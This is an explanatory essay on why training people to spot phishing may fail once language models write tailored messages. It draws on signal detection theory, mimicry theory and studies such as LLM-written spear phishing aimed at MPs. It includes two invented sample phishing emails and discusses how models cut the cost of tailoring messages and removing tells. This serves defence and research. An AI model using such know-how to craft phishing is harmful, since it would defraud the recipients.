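# Why people cannot be taught to spot phishing that looks like legitimate mail: the argument and the evidence

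## Phishing, its telltale signs, and the claim that they are disappearing

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a message disguised as legitimate in order to get a click, a password, money or access to a computer system. Email is the classic channel, but attackers also use text messages, social media and the telephone. In a mass campaign, the attacker sends the same text to every address on a list, sometimes millions. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person or a small group. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draws the same distinction in its guidance *Phishing attacks*, and adds that information about the target makes tailored messages more persuasive.

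A pretext is the invented story that gives the recipient a reason to comply, such as an unpaid invoice or a locked account. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on how working adults judge tailored messages, distinguishes the pretext from personalisation, the details that tie the story to one reader. Attackers can often collect those details from the reader's public footprint, which is everything a stranger can find openly online about that person. It is usually larger than people think. A job advert, for example, can reveal who reports to whom and which suppliers a company uses (Kosinski and Carruthers, *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous—and harder to spot*).

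An invented case shows the difference. Marta plans exhibitions at a county museum. A mass email to her might run:

> Dear valued customer, We have notice a unusual activity on you're account. Kindly confirm your details in 24 hours or account will be close permanently. Click here to confirm.

A tailored one might run:

> Hi Marta, Dan mentioned you're doing the gallery rota for the lace exhibition. The lender has moved delivery to the Tuesday, so the loading bay times have changed. New schedule is in the shared folder, could you check it works when you get a minute? Thanks, Ruth

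The second message draws on Marta's workplace, her name and job, her duties, and a colleague with a shared project. Francia and colleagues added these four kinds of detail one at a time in their experiment. A stranger could find all of it on the museum's staff page, in a press release, and in a public post by Dan. Nothing in the wording is wrong, and the real Ruth could have written it. Any clues are outside the text, in the sender's address, the link's destination, and what Marta knows about how Ruth normally sends schedules.

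### The classic tells and why they worked

For years, trainers have taught people to look for tells, meaning features that are more common in fraud than in legitimate mail. The lists vary little. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put the usual tells on a postcard: suspicious sender addresses, generic greetings, links that do not match their text, and poor spelling and grammar (CISA, 2021). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a longer list for organisations that run training exercises (NIST, 2023). It includes sender mismatches, such as a display name that reads "IT Helpdesk" when replies go to an unrelated address.

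Neil, Dawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Peering into the Phish Bowl*, applied that catalogue to 59 real phishing emails from the public collections of three American colleges. The five tells that trainers have leaned on most turned up often:

| Tell | Why it once worked | Share of the 59 emails, from Neil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors | Attackers often wrote in a second or third language and seldom proofread | 85% |
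| Generic greeting | One text went to everybody, and the sender knew nobody's name | 80% |
| Urgency | A sender with no real business with the reader used pressure in place of a reason, and needed the click before the reader checked | 47% |
| Sender name that does not fit the address | An attacker can type any display name but does not own the real organisation's address | 47% |
| Link text that hides the true destination | The click has to lead to the attacker's site, whatever the text promises | 42% |

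The colleges' collections hold only emails that somebody had reported and the IT office had confirmed, so they miss phishing that nobody noticed, which presumably has fewer tells. Neil and colleagues also counted features only in fraudulent emails, with no sample of honest mail for comparison. The two most common features were that the email mimicked a work process (92%) and that the sender posed as a colleague, friend or authority figure (86%), but these are poor tells because honest office mail consists largely of colleagues writing about work processes.

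The reasons in the middle column are also of different kinds. Language errors and generic greetings came from a shortage of skill and time. The NCSC's *Avoiding phishing attacks* (2018) explains them that way, noting that many scams start overseas and that a greeting such as "valued customer" can mean the sender does not know the reader. *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape* (O'Neill and Heiding, 2025) gives an example from outside phishing, the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, in which the fraudsters gave themselves away by misspelling "foundation" in their transfer instructions. Urgency is a technique, and a skilled attacker may want it as much as a clumsy one. Odd addresses and mismatched links arise because the attacker does not control the organisation he is impersonating, and better prose does not change that. He can register an address that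 resembles the real one but not the real one itself. In the college sample, 73% of the emails had a domain that resembled a familiar one.

Some crude messages may have been crude on purpose. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Herley analysed the scammer's problem as one of false positives, people who answer the first email but never pay. Each of them takes up hours of the scammer's time in correspondence. An absurd opening email filters out people who would have become suspicious later and leaves only the most credulous, so even a scammer with perfect English might have kept it absurd. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan extended this analysis in *LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier on Security, April 2023). If a language model handles the correspondence, doubtful victims take up almost none of the scammer's time, and the scammer can use a subtler approach that draws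 in more people. If they are right, the deliberate tells should fade along with the accidental ones.

Official advice has already begun to change. CISA's *Recognize and Report Phishing*, a later page than the postcard, describes poor grammar as something that "used to be" a common sign, and tells readers to rely on urgent language, requests for personal data, and wrong addresses or links. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, similarly says in *What Is Phishing?* that typos and generic greetings are less common now, but that phishing messages "always try to create a sense of urgency". That claim is overconfident, because the note to Marta contains no urgency, and an attacker who has a believable reason to offer can do without it. Carruthers, who runs mock attacks on companies for IBM, also expects strong emotion and recycled plots to survive as warning signs. Yet she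 says that models help attackers make their messages more urgent, and gives the example of an ordinary request to get an overdue invoice paid today. Such mild urgency is common in both phishing and legitimate mail.

### The argument, step by step

Popular writing on the subject tends to run the whole case together. In the Communications of the ACM's *Social Engineering 2.0*, a blog post on AI and cybercrime, the old phishing email is a thing that anyone with a little education "could spot … a mile away", and AI has ended that. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

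1. Tells were by-products of two limits on attackers: limited skill, above all in the reader's language, and limited effort per message.
2. Language models remove the limit on skill. Together with public footprints they also remove the limit on effort, since a model can read about a target and write to that target for almost nothing.
3. Every feature that remains in a phishing message is one that legitimate mail has too.
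4. Training can pass on only signs that separate phishing from legitimate mail.
5. Therefore, training people to spot phishing by its tells must fail.

The claim about by-products is historical, so it can be assessed using counts such as the one by Neil and colleagues, and economic reasoning like Herley's about why scammers write as they do. The evidence above supports it well for errors and greetings but poorly for addresses and links.

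Whether language models and digital footprints remove both limits depends on the price and quality of the resulting messages. Researchers can measure the price by generating messages and adding up the bill. To measure quality, they need people to judge the messages in an experiment or receive them unawares in their own inboxes, as in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which had 7,700 participants.

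The weakest step in the argument is the claim that no telltale signs remain. Testing it requires comparing phishing with the legitimate mail that the same people receive, and the result will probably depend on how much of each message is compared. The claim is plausible for the wording alone, but much less so when the comparison includes the sender's address, the link's destination and what the recipient already knows. Tests of screening software are also relevant, because a program that catches tailored phishing and lets legitimate mail through must be using some difference that still exists.

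Tailoring can also create new tells. In the experiment by Francia and colleagues, participants read messages that GPT-4o (a model from 2024) had written about their own jobs. They grew suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when a colleague would never have raised the matter by email. O'Neill and Heiding give the example of a model that does not know its target has changed jobs. Models that search the web as they write, which Kosinski and Carruthers already took for granted, will make fewer such mistakes, but public information about anyone's working life is incomplete. Only Marta and her colleagues can recognise a mistake about her rota, so no course could list it in advance, although a course could teach her to ask whether a message fits what she knows.

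Training can teach people to recognise phishing only by signs that distinguish it from legitimate mail. This claim is closer to logic than to an empirical finding, and signal detection theory makes the reasons exact. The claim does not cover other things training might teach, such as reporting a doubtful message or ringing the sender on a known number. The NCSC states that no training package can teach users to spot every attempt, but it still wants staff to learn the common features of scams and to report what they see. It also objects to relying on vigilance because people who examined every email in depth would have no time left for their work.

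Trials that compare trained with untrained staff can test this conclusion directly, but their results need careful reading. A course can fail for reasons unrelated to language models, such as people forgetting the lesson or closing the page without reading it. A course can also succeed against test messages full of spelling mistakes, but that would be weak evidence that it helps people spot a message like the note from Ruth.

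### Where the argument comes from

The first steps of this argument appeared in print within months of ChatGPT's release. *Devicing and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a paper for the Black Hat security conference, contrasted mass emails, which were easy to send but badly written, with spear phishing, which required attackers to research the target and know the target's native language. According to the paper, language models made large, high-quality campaigns far easier.

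*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) is the most often cited demonstration of the falling cost of spear phishing. Julian Hazell, then at Oxford, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write individual messages to more than 600 British Members of Parliament, using personal details from their Wikipedia pages. Each message cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity, and the whole exercise took him only a few hours.

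Tailoring a message is profitable when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the target falls for it, *v* is what the attacker then gains and *c* is the cost of writing to that target. Suppose, for illustration, that one target in twenty falls for it. If research and writing by hand cost $30 a message, only targets worth more than $600 are worth the trouble. At three cents a message, the threshold is 60 cents. Hazell argues that because wealth and power are concentrated in few hands, an attacker who pays for each message to be written by hand goes after the people at the top, while one who pays almost nothing can go after nearly everybody. This calculation leaves out the cost of exploiting a victim after the click, which models reduce less obviously.

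Hazell did not send the messages or have recipients rate them, so the evidence for their realism is a side-by-side comparison of samples. GPT-3 produced a form letter with the name left blank, GPT-3.5's email was rather vague, and GPT-4's mentioned an MP's languages, work in Europe and trade union family. Hazell concedes that parts of the emails read as exaggerated or contrived. The study therefore strongly supports the claim about price but only weakly supports the claim about quality, though its models were far less capable than those of 2026.

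Hazell writes that a model has difficulty distinguishing a request for a spear phishing email from a request for a marketing email. This resembles the claim that phishing and legitimate mail have become alike, but it is a narrower point about how hard it is for developers to prevent misuse. The model has only the request to go on, while the person who receives the email can also see who sent it and where the link goes, and knows whether to expect it. In the same paper, Hazell proposes that software could compare incoming mail with earlier messages from known contacts and flag a change in style or a suspicious address, which makes sense only if phishing still differs from legitimate mail.

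Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) made the claim more openly in the *Harvard Business Review*. Their article, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, told managers that the "only real difference" between phishing and honest mail is the sender's intent. They argued that attackers used to choose between cheap, ineffective mass mail and expensive, effective spear phishing, and that automation ends that choice by cutting the cost of an attack by more than 95%. Their evidence on quality was more mixed than their conclusion, since GPT-4's unaided emails drew half as many clicks as those written by human experts.

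From this they concluded that AI-enhanced phishing has "asymmetrical capabilities." When software defends against software, as in detecting malicious network traffic, better AI helps both sides. When the target is a person, it helps the attacker much more, because deceptive messages have become easy to produce, while making people more suspicious is as hard as ever and "the human brain cannot be patched or updated as easily" as software. O'Neill and Heiding later added that deception should benefit before other kinds of hacking, because a false email only has to be close enough for the reader to fill in the gaps, whereas a guessed password has to be exactly right.

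The three authors called detection "difficult, but not impossible", and reported that some language models recognised phishing that was far from obvious. They did not conclude that training must fail. Their description of a well-prepared company includes a simple system for reporting suspicious mail, a rehearsed incident plan, and monthly phishing training.

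## The theory: what makes a sign of fraud teachable

A person sorting email can make two kinds of error, trusting a phishing message or suspecting a legitimate one. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to measure how well radar operators told aircraft from noise, measures these errors separately. The hit rate is the share of phishing messages that the person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate messages that the person flags. Both rates are needed to judge how well someone tells phishing from legitimate mail, because a person who flags every message has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

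In the theory, every message gives the reader an impression of some strength, from harmless to very fishy. Phishing gives stronger impressions on average, but both kinds of mail vary, so they overlap. The reader flags whatever passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression that phishing makes and the average that legitimate mail makes, in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, both quantities follow from the two rates:

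*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A positive *c* means the reader leans towards trust.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Casey Canfield, Baruch Fischhoff and Alex Davis applied this theory to phishing in experiments at Carnegie Mellon University. *Better Beware* (2019) analyses two of them together, with 250 participants. After a short cartoon lesson on phishing, each participant went through the inbox of an invented office worker. It held 19 phishing emails adapted from public archives and 19 legitimate ones adapted from real mail. Participants recognised 58% of the phishing emails (the hit rate) and mistook 24% of the legitimate ones for phishing (the false-alarm rate).

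Those averages imply a *d′* of about 0.9 and a *c* of about 0.25, which indicate a modest ability to tell phishing from legitimate mail and a mild lean towards trust. The table compares that average participant with two invented readers.

| Reader | *d′* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 0.9 | 58% | 24% | 67% |
| Same ability, more suspicion | 0.9 | 80% | 47% | 66% |
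| Better ability | 2.5 | 80% | 5% | 88% |

The suspicious reader catches far more phishing than the average participant, but also distrusts nearly half of all legitimate mail and is right no more often overall. A company that counted only clicks on phishing would still call the change a success. Only the reader with the higher *d′* has become better at telling phishing from legitimate mail.

Some real participants resembled the suspicious reader. In *Gone phishin'* (2016), the university's summary of the first experiment, Canfield said that some people caught most of the phishing only because they "were biased to think everything was a phishing attack". She suspected that embedded training, a lesson that appears when someone clicks a simulated phishing link, often produces the same bias, which trials can test.

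Participants also had little idea when they were wrong. Canfield and colleagues found that participants' confidence averaged 85%, but their accuracy was 67%. When people said they were 90–99% sure about a phishing email, they were right 56% of the time. The hardest phishing email fooled 85% of participants and the easiest 15%, yet average confidence barely changed across emails. People who checked only the messages they doubted would therefore miss many of the dangerous ones.

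These scores measure judgement in a test, where people know they are looking for phishing and half the mail is fake. It is unclear how well the scores predict safety elsewhere. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, tested people whose home computers already carried monitoring software. These people detected phishing as well as the first sample did, but their scores were unrelated to the malicious software, files or web addresses on their computers. Nine in ten of the computers had malicious files, though, so there was little variation to predict.

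### The limit on any reader or program

A reader's sensitivity depends partly on the reader and partly on the messages. We can separate the two by considering an ideal reader who knows exactly how often every possible message occurs as fraud and as legitimate mail. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) works out how well an ideal reader can tell AI-written essays from human ones, and the mathematics holds for any two sources.

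Let *F*(x) be the probability that a fraudulent message is the particular message x, and *L*(x) the probability that a legitimate message is x. With equal numbers of each, the best policy is to call x fraud whenever *F*(x) is larger than *L*(x). The ideal reader then makes a mistake only when x came from the less likely source, which contributes ½ × min{*F*(x), *L*(x)} to the error. Summed over all possible messages, the error is half the overlap between the two kinds of mail. The total variation distance, *TV*, is the part that does not overlap:

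*TV* = ½ Σ |*F*(x) − *L*(x)| = 1 − Σ min{*F*(x), *L*(x)}

Best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × *TV*

The distance ranges from 0, when fraud and legitimate mail are identical and the ideal reader can only guess, to 1, when no message could belong to both kinds and the ideal reader never errs.

Suppose a reader can see only whether a message contains a language error, and that errors appear in 40% of fraudulent and 5% of legitimate messages. The distance is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, so the best accuracy is 67.5%. Flagging every message with an error achieves this, since it catches 40% of the fraud and clears 95% of the legitimate mail, for an average of 67.5%. If attackers use language models and errors fall to 5% of fraudulent messages, the distance is 0 and the best accuracy is 50%. A longer course or a better program would not help, because errors would then be equally common in both kinds of mail.

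*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives a second form of the same limit for software that screens essays. Whatever the threshold, the hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most *TV*. If *TV* is 0.35, catching 80% of the fraud means accepting false alarms on at least 45% of the legitimate mail. The two rates that Canfield and colleagues measured were 34 points apart, so the distance between Kelly Harmon's phishing and her legitimate mail was at least 0.34. It may have been much larger if participants overlooked some differences. Training can help people notice such differences, but it cannot raise the gap between the two rates above *TV*.

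More evidence can raise the limit on a reader's accuracy. Schnell points out that the limit depends on what the reader observes, and that observing more can never lower it. A reader who checks the sender's address as well as the words has a limit at least as high as one who reads only the words, and usually higher.

Several messages from one source are also better evidence than one. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) showed that two sources that are hard to tell apart from a single text become easy to separate given many independent texts. The number required grows roughly as 1/*TV*², so a *TV* distance of 0.05 requires hundreds of samples. An email provider that handles a whole campaign may have that many, if it can work out which messages belong together, but Marta, the museum planner, has only one note from "Ruth" about a loading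 bay.

Marta does have another kind of advantage. Schnell objects that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a novelist and a schoolchild write differently, and the same is true of legitimate mail. Marta can compare a message with how Ruth writes to her, and one that would be ordinary in most offices may be very odd coming from Ruth. Fraud can therefore be further from Ruth's real messages than from office mail in general.

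### When fraud is rare

Those calculations assume that half of all messages are fraudulent. Canfield and colleagues put the real share below 1% and used half only to keep the task short.

If 1 message in 1,000 is fraudulent, even a reader with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, much better than the participants managed, will mostly flag legitimate mail. Among 100,000 messages, this reader flags 80 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged messages, or about 1.6%, are fraudulent. For even half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one legitimate message in 1,250.

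Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects network intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that security researchers still had no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate has to be. The problem also affects programs that detect phishing websites. The benchmark *PhreshPhish* (2025) tests them on collections in which 0.05% to 5% of the sites are phishing, and the share of alarms that are correct depends strongly on that percentage. A score from a test with equal numbers of fake and real messages is therefore a poor guide to how often an alarm will be right in an ordinary inbox.

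The low base rate also means that a single tell never proved much. In the example where errors appear in 40% of fraud and 5% of legitimate mail, an error multiplies the odds of fraud by eight. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds go from 1:999 to 8:999, which is still a probability under 1%. The arithmetic supports teaching tells in lists, as trainers do, because three such tells, if independent, multiply the odds by 512 and bring the probability of fraud to about 34%. If only one of the three remains, the probability falls back below 1%. Tells in real phishing are not independent, since a careless writer makes several mistakes at once, so the combined effect would be smaller. Even so, language models can make a list of tells much less useful without removing every tell.

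Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, simulated the costs and benefits of training and estimated a greater net benefit from making people more cautious than from making them better at telling messages apart. This is compatible with the numbers above, which make general suspicion look like a waste of effort, because missing a fraud and checking a legitimate message have different costs. Suppose that missing a fraud costs $5,000 and that checking a message takes two minutes, worth $1. Checking all 1,000 messages takes 33 hours, costs $1,000 and prevents one loss of $5,000, so it saves money, provided that the check works. If the average loss is $500, as it may well be when most clicks lead to nothing, the checking costs twice what it saves. The case for caution depends on the cost and quality of the check, which have little to do with how well people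 recognize phishing.

### Signs that are expensive to fake

Total variation measures how well a sign separates fraud from honest mail today, but some signs stay useful longer than others. The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta explained why in *Trust in Signs* (2001). Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger has to infer a quality they can't see, such as honesty, from signs they can see. A mimic displays the sign without having the quality. Bacharach and Gambetta argued that a sign is reliable to the extent that displaying it burdens mimics more than honest people. It is fully reliable if displaying it is worthwhile for honest people but not for mimics.

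Gambetta and Heather Hamill later studied how taxi drivers decide which passengers are safe. In one of their examples, recounted by the decision-making website Farnam Street (2019), experienced drivers pick people up at well-lit corners. A robber can wait there too, but he runs a higher risk that a witness or a security camera will catch him getting into the cab, while being seen does an honest passenger no harm.

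Fluent English used to work a little like that. A bank could write it with no extra effort, whereas a fraudster working in a third language had to learn it better or pay someone. With a language model, both can write it with almost no effort. The real Ruth can easily mention the lace exhibition because she works on it. An impostor used to need an hour of research to do the same, but now needs little effort as long as information about the exhibition is public. Sending from Ruth's actual address is still easy for her and hard for anyone else, who would first have to break into her account.

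Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, turned Gambetta's account into a game between a mimic and a target who can pay to investigate. The mimic spends *e* on the disguise, gains *v* if it works and pays a penalty *k* if it fails. The target spends *d* on an investigation and loses *l* to a successful mimic. Even under investigation, a mimic gets through with probability *p*. Investigating is worthwhile only when the share of mimics among the people who display the sign is greater than

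*d* / (*l* × (1 − *p*))

If investigating means reading the words closely, *p* approaches 1 as fraudulent prose becomes indistinguishable from honest prose. The threshold then exceeds any possible share of mimics, so close reading is no longer worth the time. The target would do better to investigate something with a lower *p*.

In the game, even a mimic who is certain of an investigation will still try if *pv* is greater than (1 − *p*)*k* + *e*. A teenager buying alcohol with a fake driving licence, one of Fearon's examples, faces a real penalty (*k*). A phisher in another country faces almost none when a recipient sees through the message, and a language model reduces the cost of the disguise (*e*) to cents. With both near zero, almost any chance of success is enough. Alert readers protect themselves, but they do not give the attacker much reason to stop. Fearon also assumes that an investigation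 always clears an honest person, which makes the model more favourable to defenders than a real inbox is.

Some fraudsters leave off a disguise that they could easily afford. Herley noted that 51% of the scam emails in an online catalogue named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country, long after such stories had become a joke. He explained this with the attacker's own version of signal detection. If *P* is the chance that a person will eventually pay, *G* the gain when that happens and *C* the cost of a wasted attempt, then pursuing that person makes sense only when

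*P* × *G* > (1 − *P*) × *C*

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer who pursues everyone breaks even only when the gain from a success is 99 times the cost of a failure. Herley guesses that 1 person in 10,000 or fewer would pay in the Nigerian scam, so the scammer needs an absurd opening email to filter out people who wouldn't. The catalogue fits this explanation, but it would fit equally well if scammers copied each other's scripts.

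The filter makes sense only for frauds that need a lot of labour after the first reply. A message that wants one click on a fake login page requires no correspondence with doubters, and Herley says there is little point in restraint when failures cost nothing. The claim that deliberate tells will disappear therefore applies to long confidence tricks, where models reduce *C*. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023), Schneier and Raghavan expected one scammer to run hundreds or thousands of such conversations in parallel. In Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), researchers argued that chatbots could soon handle the whole trust-building stage, with a person taking over only to steer the victim to a fake investment site. Even then *C* does not reach zero, because somebody still has to recruit and manage people to move money out of victims'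 bank accounts.

### Honest mail that looks like phishing

Legitimate senders can make a sign of phishing less useful even if attackers change nothing. Suppose that links to unfamiliar sites appear in 90% of phishing and 5% of the museum's legitimate mail. The distance is 0.85, so the best accuracy from this sign alone is 92.5% on an equal mix of phishing and legitimate mail. Then the museum hands its payroll, staff surveys and safety training to outside suppliers, who send emails with links to their own sites. Unfamiliar links now appear in 30% of legitimate mail, the distance falls to 0.60, and the best accuracy falls to 80%.

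This problem is older than language models. Lee and Harley observed in *Phish phodder* that when security professionals misjudge a message, they usually mistake legitimate mail for phishing, because real organisations send marketing mail that looks like phishing. The legitimate emails that Canfield and colleagues used in their study contained misspellings, as real ones do. The study also included an attention check, a message telling participants to mark it as not phishing, but so many people found it suspicious that the experimenters dropped the check.

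False alarms also affect some honest writers more than others. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3%. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the figure fell to 11.6%, so help from a machine made the writing look more human. Staff who have learned to distrust awkward English could make a similar mistake. If fraudsters polish their prose until only 1% of phishing emails contain an error, while 5% of emails from honest colleagues and foreign suppliers still do, an error becomes weak evidence that the sender is honest. Anyone who still treats errors as a sign of fraud is then right 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.

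### Where the attacker has the advantage

An attacker needs only one success, so defenders have to be right every time. In *Email fraud*, a study of the psychology behind email decisions, average accuracy was 68% and no participant got every email right. If each of 100 employees has a 2% chance of falling for a message, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. A course that halves the individual risk lowers this only to 63%. Sending a message to many people can also help the defenders, as long as one report is enough to raise the alarm. If each of the 100 has a 5% chance of recognising and reporting the message, at least one will do so more than 99% of the time. Defenders lose this advantage when the attacker writes to only one person.

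Publishing a sign of fraud also helps attackers, because a fraudster can read the lists that government agencies hand out and remove the listed signs from a draft. How quickly this happens depends on how hard the sign is to remove. Trainers had warned about bad grammar for years before Neil and colleagues found language errors in 85% of the college phishing emails they studied, so the sign survived publication while correcting errors took skill and time. Once correction takes neither, attackers can easily remove the sign. A sign can survive publication if it is hard to remove, which is Bacharach and Gambetta's condition applied to training material.

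The attacker can also research the target, who usually has no way to research the attacker. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, built a tool that researched people automatically and produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases. Marta can look up only the apparent sender, Ruth, who is real and had nothing to do with the message.

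She can ask a question, however. Schnell compares a detector that reads a finished text with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who tries to work out from written answers whether the respondent is a human or a machine. The interrogator chooses each question in light of the last answer, and a good interrogator chooses those that a human and a machine would answer most differently. Such questions can raise the limit on accuracy because they produce new evidence. Replying to the suspicious email is a poor way to ask, since a chatbot may be at the other end and may answer very well. She has to ask something only the real Ruth could answer, or reach Ruth by a route that the message did not supply.

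### What the request gives away

An attacker can copy the wording of a legitimate email exactly, but a phishing attack succeeds only if money, a password or access reaches the attacker. A copy of a bank's email therefore has to link somewhere other than the bank's real login page. The distance between fraudulent and legitimate mail may then be 0 for the words alone but close to 1 for the words and destination together. In Schnell's analysis, perfect detection requires that neither source can produce anything the other can. Ordinary prose rarely meets this condition, but bank account numbers can.

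This refutes the claim that legitimate mail shares every feature left in phishing. It does much less to support training people to spot phishing, because readers may be unable to see a difference that exists. Marta does not know the address of the museum's shared folder by heart. She can notice only that a link looks unfamiliar, and legitimate mail contains unfamiliar links too. If unfamiliar links appear in 90% of phishing and 5% of legitimate mail, seeing one multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. If 1 in 1,000 messages is phishing, that raises the probability of fraud to only 1.8%.

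People may fail to use a difference even when it is visible. In Canfield and colleagues' emails, the web address was the most valid cue, and one fake used "sonna.com" where Kelly Harmon's employer would have used "soma.com". Participants missed 42% of the fakes even though they had just had a lesson on phishing.

A fraudulent invoice can copy a real supplier's invoice in everything except the account number, and the recipient cannot tell from the number who owns the account. The recipient can detect the change only by comparing the number with the one already on file. Some attackers also take over the legitimate channel. If someone has stolen Ruth's password and writes from her mailbox, the sender's address and the earlier messages in the thread are genuine, so inspecting the sender will not expose the fraud. Mimicry theory predicts that this will be rarer than imitation because it is harder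 to do. In a long confidence trick, the opening messages may ask for nothing, so the victim has no request to examine until they already trust the person making it.

In all of these cases the difference is still there, but somebody has to look it up. A course can teach people to do that, and the low base rate is much less of a problem for this kind of check. Suppose that 20 of Marta's 1,000 messages ask for money, a password or access, and that the one fraud is among them. The base rate in that group is 1 in 20, and Marta can check every message in it without first finding any of them suspicious. At two minutes each, that takes 40 minutes, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000.

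## Experiments in which people judge tailored messages

How well people recognise phishing depends partly on the messages, so a test needs a measure of how hard its messages are. When an organisation sends simulated phishing to its own staff, a high click rate may mean that the staff are careless or only that the email was difficult. NIST, whose catalogue of signs of phishing Neil and colleagues applied to the college emails, built the Phish Scale for organisations that run these tests. The scale combines the number of cues in the email with how well its story fits the recipients' work.

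The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) lists 23 cues of five types: errors, technical indicators such as a misleading sender address, visual presentation, language and content, and common tactics such as a limited-time offer. The rater counts every instance, so three misspellings and two grammatical errors make five cues. Up to eight cues are "few", nine to fourteen are "some", and fifteen or more are "many".

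For the fit with the recipients' work, which NIST calls premise alignment, the rater gives five scores from 0 to 8. The first four reflect whether the email mimics a workplace process, concerns the recipients' duties, matches current events, and makes people worry about what happens if they don't click. The rater adds these up and subtracts the fifth, which reflects how much relevant training or warning the recipients have had. A total of 18 or more is a strong fit, and 10 or less is a weak one. The two ratings together give the difficulty:

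| | Strong fit | Medium fit | Weak fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some cues | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many cues | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

The mass email to Marta, the museum planner, contains about a dozen cues, five of them language errors, and has almost nothing to do with museum work, so it is among the easier ones to spot. The note from "Ruth" contains perhaps half a dozen cues and closely fits Marta's week, which makes it very difficult to spot. A language model can make an email harder to spot both by writing fluently, which removes cues, and by using public information about the target, which improves the fit.

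However, the cue count describes only the fraudulent email, and it includes weak signs of fraud, such as mimicking a work process. The scale therefore ranks phishing emails against each other but does not measure how much any of them differs from the recipients' real mail.

### Noticing that a message does not fit

For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts had started by reading the email as they would any other, trying to work out how it related to the rest of their lives rather than counting cues. They noticed small things that seemed off, and the more they noticed, the more they wanted another explanation. Eventually a feature of the email, usually a link that asked them to do something, made them think of phishing. Only then did they look for technical details that could show whether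 it was, before deleting or reporting the email.

Wash thinks the difficult step is thinking of phishing at all. He explained in Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021) that almost everyone he talked to had noticed several problems in a fake email, but people also deal with plenty of real emails that seem odd. Once they thought of phishing, they investigated well, mostly by contacting the sender or asking somebody else. A list of warning signs helps people notice problems, which they already do, but may do little to make them think of phishing when they are busy.

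People without technical training notice much the same things. Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, asked 297 Americans to recall one suspicious email in detail. The email was unexpected for 95% of them, 76% noticed a request for action, 44% noticed links, and 41% noticed mistakes or poor quality. Wash and colleagues point out that only the recipient knows whether an email was expected, so people can contribute information that filtering software lacks.

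The survey covers only emails that people had come to suspect, so it leaves out every message that fooled them. It also gives no figure for how much legitimate mail arrives unexpectedly. One respondent's suspicious email was a genuine fraud alert from a company they used, though its phone number did not match the one on file. The respondent called that number, refused to answer the questions, hung up, and then called the company on a familiar number, where staff confirmed the alert.

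A tailored message is dangerous because it can make a request that the reader expects. In *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Distler (2023) associated insecure behaviour with time pressure and with requests that matched people's expectations.

### Four levels of workplace detail

Francia and colleagues tested how much each added level of workplace detail helps a phishing attacker. They recruited 180 American workers, who gave their name, employer, job title, responsibilities, a colleague's first name and a project they shared with that colleague. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether to open the link, investigate further, delete the email or report it as phishing. They knew throughout that every email was simulated phishing.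 The model failed to return four emails, which left 1,436 ratings.

| Level | What the model knew | Mean rating | Would open the link | Deletions per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% | 37 |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% | 43 |
| 3 | Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% | 69 |
| 4 | Also a colleague and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% | 72 |

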